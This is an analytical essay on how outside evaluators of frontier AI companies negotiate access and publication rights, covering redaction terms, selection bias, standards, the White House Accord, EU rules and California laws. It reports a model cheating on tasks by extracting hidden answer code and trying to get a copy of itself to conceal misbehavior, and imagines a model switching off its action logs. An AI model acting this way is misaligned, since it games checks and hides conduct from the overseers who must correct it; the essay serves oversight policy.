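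Krell would judge Anthropic by whether it adds embedded evaluators as its models become more capable. That is a fair test, although Anthropic can't pass it alone while METR struggles to hire. In the meantime, the six can choose a few important questions each year, pick some of them without consulting Anthropic, and publish a list of areas they didn't examine.

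## Settling what may be published

Six evaluators with an employee's access may find that a company's safety report is wrong, but the public will learn this only if the contract lets the evaluators publish. Developers and nonprofits have used four main kinds of publication terms.

Under a full *non-disclosure agreement* (NDA), evaluators report only to the company. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it tested GPT-4 and an early Claude on these terms. It still published an account in March 2023, presumably with the companies' consent. An NDA can also stop evaluators from disclosing the arrangement itself, as when Epoch's contract kept it from naming FrontierMath's funder.

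Under *publication with approval*, the evaluator writes a report and the developer decides whether it appears. Under *publication with redactions*, the evaluator decides what to publish, but the developer can first remove specified kinds of information. Under *free publication*, the developer has no say. METR could publish freely on models from DeepSeek and Alibaba because it needed nothing from either company. Evaluators usually give up some of their freedom to publish in exchange for better access.

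### How approval misleads readers

Suppose evaluators complete 100 evaluations under terms that let developers approve what is published, and 30 of them find a serious problem. The developers approve all 70 clean reports but only 6 of the 30 others. Readers then have 76 reports, about 8% of which describe a serious problem, although 30% of the evaluations found one.

All 76 published reports could be accurate, and the evaluators could honestly tell readers that nobody had changed a word. Readers are still misled because they don't know about the 24 unpublished reports, and checking the published ones wouldn't reveal the omission.

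More generally, suppose that a share b of evaluations find a problem, and that developers approve a share q of the bad reports and a share c of the clean ones. The share of published reports that describe a problem is then

b × q / (b × q + (1 − b) × c)

The table keeps b at 30% and c at 100%.

| Bad reports that developers approve | Published reports that describe a problem |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
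| 50% | 18% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

Readers can't tell from the published reports how often evaluations find problems. If 8% of published reports describe a problem, problems may be rare and developers may approve every report, or problems may be common and developers may block most of the reports that describe them.

Medicine had the same difficulty with drug trials, and since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that weren't registered in advance. A register of AI evaluations would only need to list the evaluator, the model and the starting date, with a delay if the model's existence is secret. In the example, readers would see 100 entries and 76 reports and could ask about the other 24. A missing report wouldn't prove that the evaluation found a problem, since a company might also withhold a clean report because it had cancelled the model. But even if 14 clean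 reports were also missing for reasons like that, 24 of the 38 missing reports, or 63%, would describe a serious problem.

Nobody has published figures on how often developers actually refuse approval.

### What OpenAI approved

On 19 November 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments "increase transparency around capabilities and risks". The same day, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an opening note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval. Lawyers have an obvious role in protecting secrets, but it's harder to see why that should need the communications team, which looks after the company's reputation.

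In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the following June, METR (2026) said it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the approval review would look for confidential information and would not cover conclusions about safety. METR changed none of its conclusions or its tone, and it could publish anything that depended only on public information without approval. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

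A developer with approval rights doesn't always remove embarrassing findings. METR reported that Sol cheated on its software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR also disclosed that in some incidents inside OpenAI, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected these incidents and shared them, which gives developers a reason to be open.

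On the most important question, though, METR's conclusion was favourable. It didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, based partly on benchmark scores it had received from OpenAI. An unfavourable conclusion would probably have rested on similar evidence, and OpenAI could have blocked it. The case therefore shows how OpenAI treated a mixed report with a reassuring conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence of how the company would treat an alarming one.

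Control over emphasis can matter as much as control over facts. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and called none of them robust. Someone who could edit the summary could make the model look ordinary or extraordinary by keeping only one figure, without adding a false statement.

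METR has also disclosed what it removed from its report on GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, listed three things:

- details and exact wording of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the public version

Sato wrote that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He thought the review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight.

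Losing the reasoning extracts seems minor if shorter ones remained. The checklist matters more because, judging by its name, it covered points on which METR relied on OpenAI's assurances, and the value of an assurance depends on its wording. "We have seen no sign of this" is much weaker than "we looked for this in every training run and didn't find it", and readers can't tell which kind METR received. The context about the interim report might also have helped them judge whether METR's view changed after OpenAI saw a draft. Still, Sato's list lets readers make these criticisms, which they couldn't do if METR had only said the redactions were minor. Evaluators should put such a list in the report itself, because few readers will find it in a forum comment.

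### What developers want to keep private

Customer data is the easiest case. An evaluator can almost always describe what a model did to a customer's files without revealing what was in them, so removing the data rarely weakens a conclusion.

Security is also a good reason to withhold findings, but usually only temporarily. A description of how a model got past its monitoring could help attackers until the company fixes the flaw. Researchers who find security flaws in ordinary software commonly report them privately and publish after about 90 days. Security redactions in an evaluation contract could similarly expire after 90 days unless the evaluator agrees that the danger remains, but instructions for making a virus never become safe to publish.

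Trade secrets cause the most trouble. Some developers are seeking trillion-dollar stock market valuations, so a leak to a competitor could cost them a lot. METR accepts that developers may reasonably check reports for sensitive intellectual property. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk, according to a story carried by The Indian Express.

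A contract can let a developer keep a model's architecture secret while the evaluator states how that architecture affects monitoring. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* mentions an article in The Information about new OpenAI architectures that are harder to monitor. The three fired researchers denied being its source. The design of such a model would be valuable to competitors, but everyone else has an interest in knowing that it's harder to monitor.

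Legal liability is a less respectable reason for redaction, and a company is unlikely to give it openly. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI's lawyers will presumably read the next evaluator's draft with that case in mind. None of the terms that Anthropic and OpenAI have announced make liability a ground for redaction, so a lawyer who wanted to remove a damaging passage would have to cite another ground, such as confidentiality.

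### The October 2026 negotiations

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that outside evaluators could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish.

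Reuters also saw a contract, of a kind the companies already used, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely set this condition for the firms they work with, and it does little harm when the work is meant only for the client. But an outside evaluation of an AI model is partly for the public, which is not a party to the contract.

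Both companies disputed the account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. The company said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that the evaluators controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether there had been major redactions.

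These replies contradict Reuters less than they seem to. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers. OpenAI denied wanting approval over the *full* text, but a right to redact everything confidential could still let it redact the most important pages.

One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. On 14 October, METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

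The company can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices, NDTV reported. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what it had to leave out. The categories include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. These are strong terms, and much closer to Amodei's promise than what the company had reportedly wanted ten days earlier. The main gap is that the terms, as NDTV and CNA reported them, include no deadline, though METR had asked for timely publication.

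Some other evaluators have done less well at securing publication rights. Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio, need approval to publish, while those in the second tier have rights similar to METR's. Accenture's evaluations will be done by its Faculty business, which is run by Marc Warner. When he spoke to Reuters, the evaluators hadn't settled how they would report their findings, but he said that "independence and transparency are critical".

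Anthropic has a reasonable argument for treating newcomers differently, since an organisation that has never handled a developer's secrets might reveal one without realising it. But the company could prevent that by checking newcomers' reports for confidential information, without having the power to block a whole report. Approval rights also burden newcomers most, because they have the least reputation to fall back on in a dispute. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Evaluators' open letter in September asked for independent control of findings and made no exception for newcomers.

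### OpenAI's terms for Apollo and Transluce

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, one about what training encourages models to do and the other about tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect a model working against the company. According to the terms that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, each report will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI may redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

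The limit on that right is hard to enforce because it depends on OpenAI's motive. Apollo would have to argue about why OpenAI wanted a passage removed. Anthropic's terms with METR depend mainly on subject matter, so METR can argue that a passage has nothing to do with customers, lawyers or architecture. A list of subjects that may be removed works better for the evaluator, provided it is complete and doesn't end with a phrase like "and other sensitive information".

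There is a decent argument for requiring Apollo to get OpenAI's formal attestation, or independent evidence, before it publishes what employees say, because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge. A careful journalist would also look for confirmation, but wouldn't usually need it from the organisation the story is about.

If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may disclose this and explain how it limits the conclusions. The claim may well be true and unwelcome, since OpenAI would presumably deny a false claim and confirm a true and harmless one. Readers can draw that inference only if they know what the claim was, and the quoted terms don't make clear whether Apollo may describe it. OpenAI could also decline for innocent reasons, such as checking taking too long. It would help if Apollo published how many attestations it requested and how many it received, because two refusals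 out of 20 requests would mean something quite different from 15.

A request for attestation can also expose the person who spoke. If only five people knew about a fault, OpenAI can tell from the question that one of them probably mentioned it. Apollo can reduce this risk by sending its requests in batches and including some drawn from documents. Employees also can't easily approach Apollo on their own initiative. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. OpenAI says it has a process for giving evaluators statements about things they learned informally.

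Transluce won't be able to share results about internal-only models with the public, according to Mowshowitz. This matters because a company's strongest models are often the ones it hasn't released.

The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October all objected to the new terms, arguing that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. They had feared something similar since their dismissal. Their open letter urged OpenAI not to use the firings as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships", Engadget reported.

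Mikita Balesni, one of the three fired employees, wrote that he was told in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking, and says he never shared the company's intellectual property. OpenAI maintains that all three broke its rules, but said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter.

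The three are in a bitter dispute with the company, and readers should allow for that, but they also know better than almost any outsider what an evaluator at OpenAI would need to see. One of their fears hasn't come true, since OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Their point about hiding things seems right for evidence and staff statements, over which OpenAI keeps a lot of control. It is less convincing for conclusions, because Apollo can still publish an unfavourable one and tell readers that the evidence is missing.

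### One bad finding under seven sets of terms

A hypothetical finding shows how much the terms matter. Suppose evaluators discover that in 14 of 2,000 sessions, a model used only inside a company switched off the software that logs its actions. The company has publicly described those logs as reliable. An engineer also tells the evaluators that a manager knew about the fault for six weeks and did nothing. The table assumes that each evaluator has the same evidence, although in reality some would never have seen it.

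| Terms | Conclusion that the logs are unreliable | The figure of 14 in 2,000 | The engineer's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full NDA | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| METR and OpenAI, June 2026 | OpenAI may block it | OpenAI may block it | OpenAI may block it |
| Anthropic's first tier | Needs approval | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Public | Public, unless a redaction category covers it | Public, unless a redaction category covers it |
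| Apollo and OpenAI | Public | OpenAI may redact it as confidential | Needs attestation or independent proof |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Secret while the model is internal-only | Secret | Secret |
| Free publication | Public | Public | Public |

Free publication looks best in the table, but an evaluator who had only the public product would never have seen the logs.

Under METR's June terms with OpenAI, the finding might well have appeared in full, since the informal understanding was that OpenAI wouldn't interfere with conclusions. If OpenAI had blocked it, readers would at least have known from METR's opening note that the company had to approve the text. Readers of a first-tier report from Anthropic should look for a similar note, because a report with the finding removed would look the same as one from an evaluator who had found nothing.

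Under METR's current terms with Anthropic, the public would probably learn nearly everything. The engineer's account is the part most likely to be withheld. If the company's lawyers had investigated the six-week delay, their notes would be privileged. METR could state publicly that it disagreed with a redaction, but readers could not see the passage to judge which organisation was right. Both sides could agree in advance on an outsider to read disputed passages and publish a short opinion on whether each redaction was fair.

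Apollo's readers would learn that the logs were less reliable than OpenAI had claimed, but they might not learn whether the model had switched logging off in 14 sessions or 1,400. They might also read that OpenAI had declined to attest to an employee's statement, without learning that the statement concerned a manager who ignored the fault. Apollo could negotiate for the right to publish a range when OpenAI redacts an exact figure. A range such as "fewer than 1% of sessions" would let readers judge roughly how worried to be without giving competitors anything useful.

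Transluce couldn't tell the public anything about this result, but it could take it to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That might get the fault fixed, but customers who had relied on the company's description of its logs still wouldn't know the description was wrong.

### What redaction rules don't cover

Rules on redaction don't cover evidence that a company never put in its report. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on any specific redactions. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out.

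The omission mattered because the survey was one of the weak points in Anthropic's argument. METR thought the survey results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. METR knew from its own research how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Readers who saw only a summary could have suspected these problems but would have struggled to judge how serious they were. METR tries to mark where its conclusions depend on non-public evidence, a good habit for any evaluator. It could also list the important claims in a company's report that the public cannot check.

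Redaction rules don't cover tone either. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report by METR and Redwood Research on the Hugging Face attack. The two nonprofits also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

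METR did not change the tone of its Sol evaluation, although OpenAI could legally have blocked its main conclusions. In these two cases, the hope of future invitations seems to have affected the wording more than the developer's legal rights did. The comparison is rough, since a report on a damaging security incident gives a company much more to object to, and some of the edits for clarity may have been improvements. Evaluators could let readers judge the edits by asking for all comments in writing and publishing a list of the changes they accepted. This would also make companies more hesitant to ask for softer wording.

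The contract needs a separate clause to limit delay. A developer that can't veto a report may still take three months to decide which words to redact, and by then it may have released the model and started work on the next one. The contract can give the developer ten working days to request redactions, after which the evaluator may publish. If the evaluator finds an urgent danger, two days should be enough, and the evaluator can leave out disputed details until the two sides settle them.

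## Rules set from outside the partnership

Contract terms such as a redaction deadline or a free choice of interviewees help an evaluator only while the contract lasts. The developer still decides whom to invite, can turn an evaluator away without giving a reason, and can let the agreement lapse after an unwelcome report. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate", and the members decide when an assessment is appropriate.

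Evaluators can't solve this by each bargaining harder. Suppose 12 evaluators could do a particular job and each is 90% likely to insist on strict terms. The chance that all 12 insist is only 28% (0.9^12), so a developer that wants lax terms has a 72% chance of finding an evaluator who will accept them. Even if each evaluator is 99% likely to insist, the developer still has an 11% chance. These figures are only a rough guide, because real evaluators talk to each other, but they show why one nonprofit's good contract does little for the rest of the field. An outside rule has to bind nearly all evaluators, oblige the developer directly, or make lax reports easy for readers to recognise.

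### AEF-1 and its gaps

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) mostly helps readers recognise lax reports. It is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the September open letter. METR applied it to its Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, and Transluce and SecureBio have also adopted it. Under the standard, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. The evaluator answers a checklist about its independence, including whether anyone working on the evaluation is also employed by the developer or a direct competitor.

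This deals with the cruder ways of buying a favourable finding. Every adopter answers the same questions, so readers can also compare reports and notice an awkward answer.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the checklist's questions are too narrow. The word "simultaneously" lets an evaluator who left the company being evaluated last month, or who has a job offer from it, truthfully answer no. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's pace of development was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the answer on the checklist was still "No". A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and this wasn't on the checklist either. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

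Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so readers could learn about that conflict despite the checklist. But the purpose of a standard is to cover evaluators who would not volunteer their conflicts. Adding a 48-month question would impose almost no burden because it wouldn't disqualify anybody, while a ban on recent employees would do much more harm in a field this short of researchers.

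He also found that AEF-1 doesn't expressly prevent a competitor from controlling the evaluator. For example, OpenAI could finance an organisation that assesses Anthropic, provided the evaluator disclosed any shares OpenAI held. In a milder case, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and it may have sold the stake. American heart specialists have a sensible rule for this situation when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

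The most serious gap is that only the developer decides whether to invite an evaluator back, and a standard for evaluators can't change that. An evaluator can meet every condition in AEF-1 and still worry that a harsh report will lose it the next invitation.

### The open letter's five conditions

The open letter of 18 September addressed the developers instead. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on every frontier company to embed evaluators on these terms:

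1. Evaluators are independent, disclose their conflicts of interest and have full editorial control.
2. Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators may publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board without going through its managers. Redactions are limited to a few subjects and to a fixed time.
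4. The company doesn't retaliate against evaluators for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions.
5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, apart from sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and can talk to staff one to one.

The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among the letter's signatories. Several signatories run evaluation organisations that would get work if companies agreed, but many others, such as the Princeton professor Arvind Narayanan, do not run such organisations. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't commit even their own organisations.

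The second condition would help with a problem that good contracts don't address. If only one evaluator works inside a company and it reports nothing on a subject, readers can't tell whether it found nothing or didn't look. Two evaluators that can publish their disagreements give readers a better idea of which is true, but only if they don't share blind spots.

Retaliation is the hardest of the five to prevent. The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A contract can include a promise not to sue. Continued funding helps an evaluator that charges fees, such as Apollo Research, but METR takes no money from developers, who could retaliate by cutting off its access instead. A developer can retaliate without saying so by not renewing an agreement.

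A nonprofit could make it more awkward for a developer to end the work by asking for a fixed term of at least a year, six months' notice, and the right to publish a closing report listing unfinished questions and any reason the developer gave for ending the work. These terms wouldn't force a developer to keep an evaluator it dislikes. But the notice period would give the evaluator time to finish its investigation, and the developer would know that the public will hear about the ending.

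### Four levels of assurance

Readers who trust an evaluator still need to know how much it checked. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026, proposes four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly facts about a particular system, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Starting point for all frontier AI |
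| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | More again, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company hasn't deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

AAL-1 was the highest level that existing practice had reached at the time. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, seems to be at that level. METR's embedded team at Anthropic is probably closer to AAL-2, since it can look at the company's records itself.

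Labeling each report with its assurance level would show how thorough the evaluation was. Newspapers call both a four-day test and a four-month investigation "independent", and developers benefit from the confusion. The top level is also a useful reminder that nobody can currently rule out that a developer is misleading its auditors. But a company may choose the cheapest level and advertise that it has passed an audit. Most customers also won't know what AAL-1 means unless somebody explains it.

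The paper also recommends that every finding come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change, because an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, a conclusion about a model's safeguards might lapse when the company gives the model a new tool. This would slightly reduce the mismatch over release dates, since a developer could no longer cite an old clean report on a model it has since changed.

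*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes deciding who may issue such labels through accreditation, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. This would suit an organisation like SecureBio, which knows a great deal about viruses but less about assessing a whole company. A separate "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects the auditors of listed companies, could revoke accreditation. Staff would also have to wait before moving between auditors and AI companies.

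Accreditation does less than people tend to expect. It keeps out incompetent evaluators and those with obvious conflicts of interest, but the threat of losing a licence works only if somebody is likely to find the bad work. Pollution auditors in Gujarat could already lose their licences, and many falsified readings anyway. Accreditation could also start too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. A list of approved methods could easily make evaluators keep using a weak test because it is accredited.

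The paper's ideas about demand are more promising, because they would give developers a reason to accept audits even if no law required them. Governments could make audits a condition of buying AI for hospitals or the military. They could also require suppliers to carry insurance for AI-related harm. Insurers are unusually good clients for an evaluator because they pay if the audit misses something, so they want it to be accurate, whereas a developer may want only the certificate. But some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and if that becomes normal, they will no longer have this incentive.

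Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They probably favour more auditing, but they also know from experience which terms developers resist.

### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditor

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect industry fees to pay them, and assign them to audits, so that developers could not choose their own. The government would oversee the auditing firms. The proposal resembles the pooled fund in Koivula and Tlaie's plan, but with a public body instead of a private one.

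Like that fund, the clearinghouse would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work. However, it wouldn't settle what auditors may see, and its fee structure is opt-in.

Opt-in audit schemes can attract more developers than one might expect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest audits would lead customers to value four developers at 90, 70, 50 and 30, and that an audit costs 15. Customers value each unaudited developer at the average for the unaudited group. That average is 60 at first, so the best developer opts in and gains 30. The average for the other three is then 50, so the developer worth 70 also joins and gains 20. The average for the last two is 40, and the developer worth 50 would gain only 10, less than the audit costs, so both stay out.

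The scheme then audits only the two companies that needed it least. If the cost fell to 5, the third would join, and customers could guess why the last one hadn't. So a low fee matters a lot, and subsidies from donors or the government would be well spent. The example also assumes that customers care about safety audits, which is doubtful when the harm would fall on someone else.

In their proposal, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh prefer overseeing private auditors to having an agency do the tests, partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent of politics. But the clearinghouse would also be a federal body. An administration that disliked an evaluator might deny it accreditation or stop sending it work, and the evaluator would then lose its work with every developer at once. Giving the clearinghouse's directors fixed terms and publishing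 the reasons for each refusal would help, though the same court decisions may limit how far Congress can protect the directors.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The clearinghouse is only a proposal, but the six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have already promised to work with an outside auditor. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the Accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, for example for hacking and for help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

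On 3 December the companies and the government agreed on dates, as Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will put its internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- Also by 31 January, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

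The auditor is therefore in place up to a month before the standards it is supposed to check. That could be useful if companies ask auditors to comment on drafts, but an auditor that helped write a standard will find it harder to criticise. The companies also write the standards themselves, and a company can easily pass an audit against a weak standard.

The Accord leaves most of the earlier questions open. It creates no common auditor and prescribes no testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could meet the deadline with a nonprofit evaluator such as METR, or with a large consulting firm that also sells the company's products. Few experienced evaluators are available and less than four weeks remain, so a company that hasn't yet chosen an auditor may well pick such a firm. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the published accounts of the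 Accord mention no duty to show them to anyone else.

The Accord does add to earlier commitments. Koivula and Tlaie note that several leading developers had already pledged to support third-party evaluations when they joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The Accord's six signatories have now also set a date for hiring an auditor. Auditors can also go to the board if managers ignore a finding, which is close to part of the open letter's third condition. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. For now President Trump prefers what he has called corporate "self-policing", according to law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A federal task force is due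 to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the beginning of February, just after the second deadline.

### The EU Code of Practice

European rules come closer to making outside evaluation a legal duty. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. The requirement to use outside evaluators comes from the 2025 Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, rather than from the Act itself.

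Koivula and Tlaie point out that the Code sets out when independent assessments are required. Signatories promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for serious risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this if the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

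Both exceptions are reasonable, but they give the developer considerable discretion. The company makes the first judgement about whether a new model is similar enough to an old one. With only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, it may also honestly find that nobody suitable is free. Much depends on what "qualified" and "independent" mean. The EU's AI Office held a workshop on this question, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the resulting report. Developers will use the second exception more often if the definition is strict, and can pick a friendlier evaluator if it is loose.

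The Code therefore makes it harder for companies to refuse outside evaluation, but they still choose the evaluator. A developer that doesn't sign, as Meta refused to in 2025, has to persuade the Commission in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code helps a nonprofit negotiate with a signatory, because the company may need the partnership as much as the nonprofit does.

### State laws in the US

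California went furthest among the states when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026) give their text and history.

SB 813 creates the status of *independent verification organisation* for auditors that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. By 1 January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for this status and the procedures for revoking it. These organisations may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but their pay may not depend on the results. They must not be controlled by those companies or have any operational or management dependence on them. The dependence condition could matter for evaluators that run most of their analysis on a developer's free tokens, though the agency will have to decide what dependence means.

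SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, does not require any developer to hire such an organisation. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors instead. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering, and members of the public will be able to report misconduct to the registry. Auditors may not seek or negotiate a job with a company while they are auditing it, which closes one of the gaps Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. An earlier draft also included a 12-month ban on job moves in either direction, but the summary of the final law does not. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

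Much of what METR and Apollo Research do may not count as a covered audit. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, and AB 1405 presumably means the same thing. A test of whether a model can design a virus doesn't obviously qualify. But another California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An evaluator who checks whether a company follows its own framework would probably be conducting a covered audit. Zvi Mowshowitz found this kind of check lacking in OpenAI's November agreements, and from 2029 evaluators may need a registration number to do it.

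Other states are further behind. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study of verification organisations, including whether the state could license them, with a report due by 1 November 2026. In New York, a bill on outside verification of developers' compliance with the state's safety rules went to a State Assembly committee in July 2026. In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, are sponsoring the Great American AI Act, which builds on the verification model, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner article by the nonprofit Fathom. Fathom helped to invent the model, so it is not a neutral source.

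### When rules protect the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built assessment system could miss the most important risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. It covers only tools that replace or substantially assist a human's decision, so an employer can often argue that no audit is due because a manager makes the final choice.

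The history of SB 813 shows how a law could end up protecting companies. An early version let a developer defend itself against an injury lawsuit by showing that a state-approved body had certified the model. A later version weakened this defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is only relevant evidence and doesn't settle the case.

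Legal protection for certified developers would change which auditors they want. Without it, a developer gains from an audit only if people believe the result, so it has reason to avoid a lenient auditor with a bad reputation. If a certificate helps the developer win lawsuits, it is useful even when nobody believes it. The developer would then want the most lenient auditor the state allows, and auditors would compete to be the most lenient. Credit ratings worked somewhat like this before the 2008 financial crisis, when bank rules rewarded holding highly rated securities and so created demand for the high ratings themselves.

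Companies need some reason to join a voluntary scheme, though, and legal protection gives them one. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes partial immunity as the core of Fathom's proposal to the states. By removing it, California made its scheme safer for people who might sue, but less attractive to developers. A compromise would be a presumption of reasonable care that disappears if the developer chose the auditor or withheld anything the auditor asked for. To get protection, developers would then have to give up the powers that make audits unreliable.

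### The case for voluntary schemes

Voluntary rules take effect much faster. METR was already using AEF-1 in May, and the companies that signed the Accord on 29 September are due to have auditors three months later. California's criteria may take until 16 months after the law was signed, and its registry may take more than two years. Models improve from month to month, so a rule that arrives in 2029 may describe tests that nobody runs any more.

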